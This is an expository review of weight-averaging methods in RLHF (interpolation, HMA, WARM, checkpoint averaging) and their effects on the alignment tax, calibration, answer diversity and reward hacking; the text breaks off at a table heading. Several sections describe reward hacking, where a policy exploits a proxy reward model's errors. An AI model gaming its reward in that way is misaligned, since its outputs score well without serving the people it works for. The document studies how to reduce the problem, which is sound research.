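# Weight averaging of policies and reward models in RLHF: effects on the alignment tax and reward hacking

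## The two problems and the idea of averaging weights

Weight averaging combines several neural networks with the same architecture into one by taking the mean of their corresponding parameters. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people prefer. RLHF has two well-known side effects. The model can lose some of the abilities it had before, which is called the alignment tax. It can also drift towards answers that score highly with the automatic judge used in training but are no better, which is called reward hacking.

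### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work follows. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labellers wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The resulting SFT model has weights θ_sft. Like any language model, it assigns a probability π_sft(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a function like π_sft a policy.

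Next the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To get from pairs to scores one assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

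P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means that people prefer the answer 73% of the time, a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ]

with E the average over the preference data. These data are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training set with about 70% accuracy.

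In the last step reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. Starting from the SFT model, the algorithm samples answers, scores them with the reward model and makes the high scorers more probable. It maximises

J(θ) = E_x[ E_y r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_sft) ]

where x runs over the prompts and y over answers from the current policy π_θ. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_sft(y|x)) over answers from π_θ. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours answers to which the SFT model gave little probability. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away; Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

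### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" was in use by December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a general concern that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They compared test scores with and without a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations before each question, and used no reinforcement learning. On two sets of Python programming problems, small models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at all model sizes. They added that more intensive interventions might well reduce performance more.

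Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement for RLHF itself. The table gives their scores for models with 175 billion parameters, prompted with a few solved examples. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
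| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On SQuADv2, the RLHF model scores nearly 18 points below GPT-3 and 14 below the SFT model. On HellaSwag, it scores about three points below GPT-3 but almost two points above the SFT model. Reinforcement learning started from a separate, more lightly trained model that the team prepared for that purpose, so even the SFT scores are not exactly those of the starting model. An alignment tax is therefore always relative to a stated starting model. Ouyang and colleagues measured it from GPT-3, whereas *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measures it from the instruction-tuned model that enters RLHF.

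The last column shows the remedy in the InstructGPT paper, which was to mix updates on ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning. This restored performance on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag but left DROP and translation scores below GPT-3's. It also doubled the training time, and it requires the pretraining data, which Lin and colleagues note developers often do not publish. Averaging is appealing partly because it needs neither the pretraining data nor a change to the training run.

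### Reward hacking

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that it scores highly. Some of those answers are good, but others score highly because the estimate is wrong. Lambert, in lecture slides on RLHF, gives as examples long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to trigger a high score.

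Checking for this with human judges at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

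The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This pattern is called reward hacking, or reward overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising during RLHF while the quality it stands for stops rising or declines. Later experiments often keep this design and call the separate checking model's score the control reward.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve. Let d be the square root of the KL between the trained policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

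R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, so a smaller b lets the policy travel further before quality turns down. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more preference data also improved the gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The explanation Gao and colleagues favour for the downturn is distribution shift. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model picks up the rule "longer is better", and the policy moves to lengths at which the rule no longer holds.

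They acknowledge that human labels can also miss what people actually want, and that using a gold model as the truth cannot reveal this second kind of error.

A recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how far it is worth moving the policy for a given amount of data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In the paper's theory, the gain in gold reward grows roughly no faster than the square root of the KL budget K or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. The measurements fit this form closely (R² between 97% and 99%). Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful KL budget. The upper bound holds however one fits the proxy to the comparisons, so within the theory, averaging several reward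 models trained on the same comparisons could bring a policy closer to the bound but could not raise it. This is suggestive at most, because real reward models also draw on what they learned in pretraining, which the theory leaves out.

### The KL penalty and its limits

The usual defence against both problems is the KL term, and the objective J has an exact solution that shows how it works:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_sft(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

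If two answers are equally likely under the SFT model and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends up with about 52% of their combined probability when β = 10, 73% when β = 1, and practically all of it when β = 0.1. These shares are the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model. A large β therefore restrains reward hacking and keeps the policy near a model that still had its old abilities, but it limits real improvement to the same degree.

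*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares policies on both KL and reward. The best available compromises form a Pareto front, where any further gain on one goal means a loss on the other. For the alignment tax, the axes are reward and scores on older tests. A method is an improvement in this sense if it moves the whole front rather than picking a different point on it.

The KL penalty works less well in practice than its formula might lead one to hope. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. At a given KL, it raised the *proxy* score with no measurable gain in the gold score. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings, but it matters for the averaging methods because a higher proxy score at a given KL need not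 mean better answers. They also warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Averaging weights is another way to produce a new policy, so the warning probably applies to it too.

The evidence is even less encouraging for the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward fell sharply, and the regressions on DROP and SQuAD remained. One likely reason is that the KL term averages over the prompts in the reinforcement-learning set, so it does not directly limit how the policy changes on other prompts.

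### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

There are two ways to combine M networks with weights θ₁ to θ_M. A prediction ensemble runs all of them on the same input and averages their outputs. Weight averaging averages the weights first and runs the single resulting network. As Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM*, an ensemble's memory and computation grow in proportion to M, while an averaged network needs only as much of each as a single member.

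The two procedures would give identical results if the output were a linear function of the weights. In a neural network it is not, and the smallest possible example is enough to show the consequences. Let a network have one input x and one hidden unit, with output

f(x) = v · max(0, w · x)

The unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Here are three pairs of such networks, each with the input x = 2.

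| Network A (w, v) | Network B (w, v) | Separate outputs | Mean of the outputs | Output with mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 2 and 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.42 |

In the first row, A responds only to positive inputs and B only to negative ones. Their input weights average to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input, although the ensemble still works. In the second row, A and B compute exactly the same function with different weights, but the network with their averaged weights computes a different function. Weight averaging comes close to the ensemble only in the third row, where the two networks have similar weights. When both input weights and x are positive, the gap between the two results is the difference in w times the difference in v times x/4, ignoring the sign. Halving both differences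 therefore reduces the gap to a quarter of its size.

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. It can work when both started from the same pre-trained model and fine-tuning has not moved them too far apart. The usual test is linear mode connectivity, which means that performance does not dip along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Weight averaging can also succeed without approximating an ensemble. The merged network takes less compute to run than an ensemble, but it is a different function and may perform better or worse.

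One more definition makes the later procedures easier to follow. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights from which fine-tuning started, τ = θ_ft − θ_start. Averaging several models with a common start means adding the mean of their task vectors to that start. Mixing a single fine-tuned model with its starting point means adding only a share η of its task vector:

θ_start + η · τ = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_ft

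With η = 0 one has the starting model back, and with η = 1 the fully trained one.

### From checkpoints to RLHF

The simplest version averages checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in a single training run. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT by keeping an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, in which older copies count for less. Copies from one run are similar, which limits how much averaging them can help. Wortsman and colleagues went beyond a single run in two 2022 papers. Their WiSE-FT mixes the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its starting point, to keep the robustness to unfamiliar data that fine-tuning tends to erode. Their model soups average the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings from the same pre-trained weights. Both papers dealt mainly with image classification, where, unlike in RLHF, the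 right answer is known and accuracy is easy to measure.

This work led to three uses in RLHF. Lin and colleagues average the weights of the models from before and after RLHF to recover abilities lost to the alignment tax. WARM (weight averaged reward models) merges several reward models into one to make the reward harder to hack. WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) averages policies at three stages of RLHF to ease the conflict between learning from the reward model and staying close to the SFT model, aiming for more reward at the same KL.

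## Experiments that mix the weights from before and after RLHF

Mixing the weights from before and after RLHF requires two saved models and no further training. Researchers mix the weights at several values of the mixing ratio η and test each resulting model. Lin and colleagues published the founding study of this remedy for the alignment tax in 2023 and revised it in 2024.

### The experiment on OpenLLaMA-3B

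Lin and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with 3 billion parameters. They chose it because its pre-training data are public, which let them compare averaging with replay of those data. They first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting SFT model is the point η = 0 in everything that follows.

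For RLHF, the team used a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and an algorithm called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the current model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning on those 2,048 answers produces the model for the next round. They ran ten rounds without a KL penalty.

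"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" measures the tax on three groups of tests: four multiple-choice sets labeled common sense (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), two reading comprehension sets (SQuAD and DROP), and a French-to-English translation set. As the reward rose from round to round, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores improved at first and declined only later. A model from partway through training can therefore beat both the starting and final models on the common sense questions without any averaging, so an interpolated model that does the same may not show a benefit specific to averaging.

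### Interpolation against the alternatives

Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with most of the standard ways to stop a network from forgetting.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses the model from an earlier round | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Charges for the sum of absolute changes in the weights | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
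| L2 penalty | Charges for the length of the task vector | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Charges for changes in the output probabilities | Three strengths, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ |
| Replay | Mixes pre-training text into the RLHF data | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty | Charges for KL from the SFT model | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
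| Interpolation | Mixes the weights after training | η from 0 to 1 |

Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward, and the methods differed in how much reward they lost for a given reduction in the tax. On a plot of reward against test scores, the front for interpolation lay above nearly all the others that used no pre-training data. Interpolation also did better than a moving average of the weights along the training run, which earlier work had proposed for the same purpose.

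Replay, the remedy used for InstructGPT, did better than interpolation on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. The introduction to one version of the paper says interpolation did better on reading comprehension, but the results section says replay did. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens, so even the largest replay setting added only 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pre-training set. The paper puts the coverage at 0.03%, which would be the share for 400 million tokens.

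The team switched to PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, to test the KL penalty. A stronger penalty recovered some of the lost ability, but interpolation recovered much more at the same reward. The comparison is limited because, across more than 20 runs, PPO training with a KL coefficient below 0.05 collapsed before reaching its best reward. The KL curve therefore has only three points and omits the weakest penalties.

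Testing a new strength of the KL or L2 penalty requires another training run, while testing a new η takes only a few seconds of arithmetic and an evaluation. Interpolation's front can therefore be sampled as densely as one likes, and a densely sampled front looks better than a sparse one even when the two methods are equally good. Interpolation does save developers compute, but readers can't separate that advantage from one in quality using the plotted curves, which also lack error bars.

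The reward on the OpenLLaMA curves comes from the team's own reward model, and the paper mentions no separate judge for this part of the work. Gao and colleagues call this kind of score a proxy. The experiment can show that interpolation keeps the proxy reward while restoring older abilities, but the curves can't show whether the interpolated model exploits the reward model's errors less than the fully trained one.

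### Averaging one third of the network

η can vary between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They mixed the weights of one part with the corresponding SFT weights and kept the RLHF weights in the other two.

Averaging the middle or output layers traded reward for ability, but averaging the input layers raised both the reward and the scores on older tests. The effect also appeared with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

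If moving the first third of the network's weights partway back to their SFT values raises the reward, then some of the changes RLHF made to those layers helped neither the reward nor the model's earlier abilities. Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a theoretical proposition about feature diversity, based on the view that early layers compute low-level features shared by all the tasks. The experiment is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning adds noise to layers that needed little change and averaging removes part of it.

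### Heterogeneous Model Averaging

The next step is to give each part its own coefficient. As a first check, the team started from a common η of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and lowered it by 0.1 in either the output part alone or both the middle and output parts. Some of these uneven mixes beat the front of plain interpolation, and some did so on all test groups.

Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA, called Adaptive Model Averaging in an earlier version of the paper) automates the search. It divides the network into K blocks, three by default, and builds block k from the SFT weights θ_sft and the post-RLHF weights θ_rlhf as

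θ_k = (1 − η_k) · θ_sft,k + η_k · θ_rlhf,k

It then looks for the coefficients that maximise the expected reward, subject to the condition

(η₁ + … + η_K) / K = η

Without the fixed mean, the search would tend to move towards the fully trained model, because RLHF trained that model to earn high reward. The fixed mean is a rough substitute for a limit on the alignment tax. The objective doesn't measure any of the abilities the model had before RLHF, which also means that HMA needs no data from the tasks it is meant to protect.

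Maximising reward directly would mean another round of reinforcement learning, so Lin and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The RLHF model answers prompts from its training set.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the team samples about 2,000 from the 5,000 best.
3. Gradient descent adjusts only the K coefficients, so that the merged model gives these answers the highest possible probability.

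The procedure finds the merge that best imitates the RLHF model's most successful responses, for a given average distance from the SFT model. It has only three free parameters, so there is little room for overfitting. Raising K to 6 and then 9 increased the reward at a given mean but lowered reading comprehension. The overall trade-off became slightly worse, though it stayed better than with a single η. At K = 3, HMA improved on plain interpolation for rejection sampling, PPO and DPO.

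The paper defines HMA with coefficients whose mean equals the target, but its formula for computing them makes their *sum* equal the target. With three blocks and a target of 0.2, the mean would be 0.067. The formula is probably missing a factor of K, and any reimplementation that copies it would have the same error.

### The recommended value and the test on Zephyr

Lin and colleagues call the mixing coefficient α and recommend α = 0.2, at which they report a lower tax with no loss of alignment performance. In their formulas, α multiplies the post-RLHF weights, and the sweep in their appendix runs from the instruction-tuned model to the post-RLHF model. So α is the same as η, and the recommended model is 80% SFT weights and 20% post-RLHF weights.

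That recommendation is surprising because it implies that one fifth of the task vector is enough to keep the whole gain in reward. This would be more plausible if the model kept four fifths. The range plotted for HMA, 0.1 to 0.6, would also make more sense if α were the share of *SFT* weights, in which case the recommended value would be η = 0.8. Nothing in the printed formulas supports this reading, but the two readings give such different values that the number isn't safe to reuse without a sweep.

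The team also applied HMA with α = 0.2 to two released chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Zephyr-7B-β was trained from Mistral-7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and the model from the supervised stage serves as η = 0. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark whose win rate is the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a reference answer from GPT-4. Zephyr-7B-β's DPO training used preferences derived from GPT-4's ratings, so GPT-4 is not an independent judge of that model.

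| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight differences favour HMA. The paper gives no uncertainties, but if the win rates come from AlpacaEval's standard set of 805 prompts, 8.10% is about 65 wins and 9.32% about 75. The standard error of a proportion p over n prompts is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 1.0 percentage point for each model. This gives about 1.4 points for the difference between them, more than the observed gap of 1.22 points. Both models answered the same prompts, which reduces the error, but their results would have to correlate at about 0.8 for the gap to reach two standard errors.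 For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the gap of 0.2 points is one or two prompts.

The gain in reading comprehension is more convincing. Even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, a gap of 1.46 points would reach two standard errors with roughly 9,000 questions per model, and the standard development sets of SQuAD and DROP together contain more than twice as many. If the team used the full sets, this gain is probably real, and the similar gain of 1.3 points for the second model supports it. The common-sense gain of 0.21 points would take about 45,000 questions to distinguish from zero, even if the original and merged models differed on only one question in twenty.

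The table is good evidence that the merge recovered some reading ability without making the answers detectably worse in GPT-4's judgment, but weak evidence that it improved them. Because the table includes neither the SFT models nor plain interpolation, it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax HMA removed, or whether the separate coefficients made any difference on this test.

### Mixing with the pre-trained model: accuracy and calibration

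Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the weights of the pre-trained model, before any instruction tuning (η = 0), with those of the developer's released instruction-tuned version (η = 1). They describe the earlier work by Lin and colleagues as mixing from the pre-trained model as well, but that work started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned. A small η therefore undoes part of RLHF in the study by Lin and colleagues, but in the 2025 study it also undoes SFT, and with it much of the model's ability to follow instructions.

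Hu and colleagues were interested in a cost that accuracy scores miss. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. To measure this, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

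Across seven models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, post-training changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options, by at most three percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all seven, usually at least tenfold. For Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 0.024 to 0.533. The instruction-tuned model answered about 40% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.533 means its average confidence was above 90%.

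The table shows this model's scores at points along the line. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. MATH here includes only the hardest level of a set of competition problems. ToxiGen tests for toxic content, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

| η | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
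| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

These merges use spherical interpolation, which mixes the weights along an arc instead of a straight line. For this model, linear interpolation gave nearly the same numbers.

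On MMLU-Pro, the model halfway between the two parents (η = 0.5) is more accurate than either and has half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned one. Hu and colleagues report peak gains of over four points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, but they measure these from the instruction-tuned parent. The pre-trained parent scores higher here, and the peak gains over it are 1.9 and 2.5 points.

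They also conclude that merging helps more as models grow. This holds in the Gemma family, but the trend is weak in the Qwen2.5 family, where the peak gain over the instruction-tuned parent is about 1.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion.

The other columns are evidence against using η = 0.5 as a general default, as Hu and colleagues suggest. At that value, the 12-billion model loses 30 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH. The paper calls merges "Pareto-superior" based only on accuracy and calibration on a given benchmark, so a merge can qualify while losing most of what made the model an assistant. Setting η = 0.9, which gives the pre-trained weights a one-tenth share, barely lowers the IFEval and MATH scores, but it reduces the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, erasing about two thirds of the improvement from post-training.

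Hu and colleagues state that no merge is less safe than the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. But their Qwen2.5 merges score up to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and merges in both families score up to about 2.5 points above it on a test of hazardous knowledge, where a higher score is worse. Gaps of this size may be noise. Comparing a merge with the pre-trained model helps show what attackers can obtain, but someone who wants to deploy the merge needs to compare it with the instruction-tuned model it would replace, and that comparison shows a large loss of safety.

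If calibration is the only concern, temperature scaling is better known and takes less work. It divides the model's output scores by a constant chosen on labelled data. Hu and colleagues point out that this cannot change which answer ranks first, so it cannot raise accuracy, and that it needs labels for each task. They do not report a direct comparison with weight mixing, so it is unclear how much of the same improvement in calibration a single well-chosen constant would have achieved.

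### Lost diversity of answers

The overconfidence seen in multiple-choice tests also affects free text, where a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will write much the same thing every time. Hu and colleagues merged the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that, on open-ended prompts, the merges combined quality and variety better than a linear trade-off between the two parents would. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a human population's answers, their best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned parent and 7.7 for the pre-trained one.

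Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, examined the loss of diversity in mathematics, where it has a precise cost. Let ρ be the probability that one sampled solution to a problem is correct. The probability that at least one of K samples is correct is then

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K

If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one and never the other, both have an average Pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first model's average rises to 94%, while the second's stays at 50%. Repeated attempts help only if the model varies its approach on the problems it gets wrong.

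Dang and colleagues capture this in a bound on the average over problems:

E[Pass@K] ≤ 1 − ( (E[1 − ρ])² + Var(ρ) )^(K/2)

The first term in the bracket is the squared average error rate, and the second is the spread of success rates across problems. During fine-tuning on solved problems, the average error fell while success rates drifted toward 0 and 1. Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@K for larger K peaked early and then declined.

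To remedy this, they averaged the last checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with an early one, taken after the first of ten passes through the data. Neither checkpoint has been through RLHF, and the early one has already had some SFT, so a lower η undoes only the later part of SFT. Most experiments weighted the two checkpoints equally. With Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher Pass@K than the early one for a range of mixing values. When a reward model or a majority vote picked one answer from many samples, the averaged Gemma model gained 5 to 7% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

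Sampling at a higher temperature, the usual way to make answers more varied, reduced the spread between problems but raised the average error, whereas weight averaging lowered both. No checkpoint of the ordinary run reached the final averaged model's Pass@K at any temperature between 0.7 and 1.6.

Dang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training from the averaged weights reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than training from either the late checkpoint or an earlier one chosen for its diversity. They also proved, for a toy problem with several equally good actions and one bad one, that two common reinforcement-learning algorithms without a KL penalty end up choosing a single good action. With the penalty, one of these algorithms keeps the good actions in their original proportions. The exact solution of the RLHF objective likewise keeps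 the SFT model's ratio of probabilities between two answers with equal reward. Reinforcement learning of this kind can preserve diversity at best, so it helps to restore lost diversity beforehand.

This is evidence for averaging *before* reinforcement learning, on problems where a program can check the answer. Applying it to a learned reward model, or to averaging after reinforcement learning, is an extrapolation. Dang and colleagues again found that both measures improved when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems. They leave larger models to later work.

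### Choosing η for a finished model

A value of η chosen for one model can't safely be reused for another. In the merges by Hu and colleagues, this is clearest on instruction following, where moving from η = 1 to η = 0.9 lowers the IFEval score by one point for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 15 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 points for Llama-3.1-8B. One therefore has to sweep η for each model, including when the mix is the last step of a longer procedure, as in WARP.

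A developer must first choose which weights to put at η = 0. To undo some of RLHF and nothing else, they need the SFT checkpoint from which that RLHF run started. Outsiders often have only the pre-trained and final models, so every gain they make in calibration or older abilities reduces instruction following to some extent.

The sweep takes little compute. Steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1 are a reasonable start, with finer steps where the scores change quickly. There is little reason to go beyond 1, because when Hu and colleagues doubled the length of the Gemma model's task vector, IFEval fell to 10% and MATH to below 1%. A single score can be misleading. In Hu and colleagues' linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval is 50% at η = 0.5, 33% at 0.6 and 57% at 0.9, while the scores of the spherical merges rise almost smoothly over the same range. The drop at 0.6 may come from the evaluation or the merging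 software, and a developer who tried only one of these values would not have noticed it.

Each merged model needs at least two scores, one for alignment and one for the abilities that RLHF damaged. The alignment score should come from human judges or a control reward model, since the proxy that RLHF maximised may overrate merges close to the fully trained model. Both scores should be measured on data reserved for choosing the merge, and the final report should use a fresh test set. If nine merges were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true score. On a test like AlpacaEval that is around 1.5 points, more than the gain reported for Zephyr-7B-β. Neighbouring merges give similar answers, so the actual selection bias is smaller, but a fresh test set removes it.

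The last check is to test the merged model on an ability that was not used to choose the coefficients. Lin and colleagues showed the need for this with AdaMerging, an existing method that can learn a separate coefficient for every layer. When they used it to set all 26 coefficients from labelled reading-comprehension data, the merged model did poorly on common sense, which the data did not cover.

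Someone choosing η for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by MMLU-Pro accuracy alone would pick 0.4 and lose 36 points on IFEval. If they also required IFEval to stay within two points of the instruction-tuned model, they would be left with η = 0.9, which looks safe on MATH too. But if they held ToxiGen back as a final test, they would then find a drop of 28 points. The sensible options would be to search between 0.9 and 1, mix with the SFT checkpoint if it is available, or leave the model as it is.

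## Experiments with averaged reward models

WARM averages the weights of reward models, one stage earlier than methods that average the policy's weights after RLHF. Those methods leave the reward model unchanged, and its errors have already shaped the policy by then. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind released WARM in January 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. They claim that an averaged reward model is harder to exploit than a single one and takes less compute to run than an ensemble.

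### The WARM procedure

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Where the language model had a score for every possible next token, a linear layer ω now turns the network's internal features into a single number. WARM trains M of these models and merges them:

1. Freeze the weights of the SFT model and train only the new layer ω. This step is called linear probing, and all M runs start from the same probed layer.
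2. Fine-tune M copies of the whole network from (θ_sft, ω) on the same preference data. Each run sees the data in a different order and may have its own learning rate and dropout probability, which is the share of units that training switches off at random.
3. Average the M resulting sets of weights, φ₁ to φ_M, with equal shares:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

A randomly initialized layer would start out badly wrong, and the first updates would distort the features below it to compensate. Starting from the probed layer instead keeps each run closer to the shared starting point, so the M networks stay close enough to one another to average.

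The reward models also have to differ, or averaging them gains nothing. So Ramé and colleagues varied the training settings slightly, using learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and dropout of 5% or 10%. They also tried averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less training, but this helped less. They attribute this to early checkpoints being less accurate and late ones being too similar.

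An optional variation, called Baklava after the diamond shape of its diagram, adds diversity by starting the M runs from different checkpoints of one SFT run, here after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Much earlier checkpoints would have produced less accurate reward models.

For the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar summaries, and averaged the best M in equal shares. WARM with M = 2 is therefore the mean of the two best models. Adding models from best to worst gave better accuracy than adding them from worst to best, so the labelled test set is in practice part of the method. The single-model baseline also benefits from this selection, since it is the top-ranked model of the ten.

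### Memory and computation

WARM and a prediction ensemble both need M fine-tuning runs. A developer who planned to try several learning rates will have these models anyway, and merging them takes negligible extra compute.

WARM saves memory and computation over an ensemble during reinforcement learning, when every member of the ensemble has to score every answer. With the batches of 128 answers that Ramé and colleagues used, an ensemble of six would compute 768 scores per training step and WARM 128. Total training time would fall by much less than a factor of six, because the policy has to generate each answer token by token, whereas a reward model processes the finished answer in one pass.

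This comparison assumes an ensemble of complete networks, but the members of an ensemble can instead share most of their weights, which brings memory use much closer to WARM's. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another way of merging reward models, lists ensembles whose members differ only in their final linear layers and others whose members differ only in small LoRA updates. It cites a finding that the LoRA kind protects better against reward hacking. The WARM experiments don't include either kind.

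### The test bed

All the reinforcement learning and best-of-N experiments use one task, TL;DR, in which a model summarises posts from the website Reddit. The training set has 123,000 posts with pairs of summaries written by versions of GPT-3. The other models come from Google's PaLM family, in three sizes:

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
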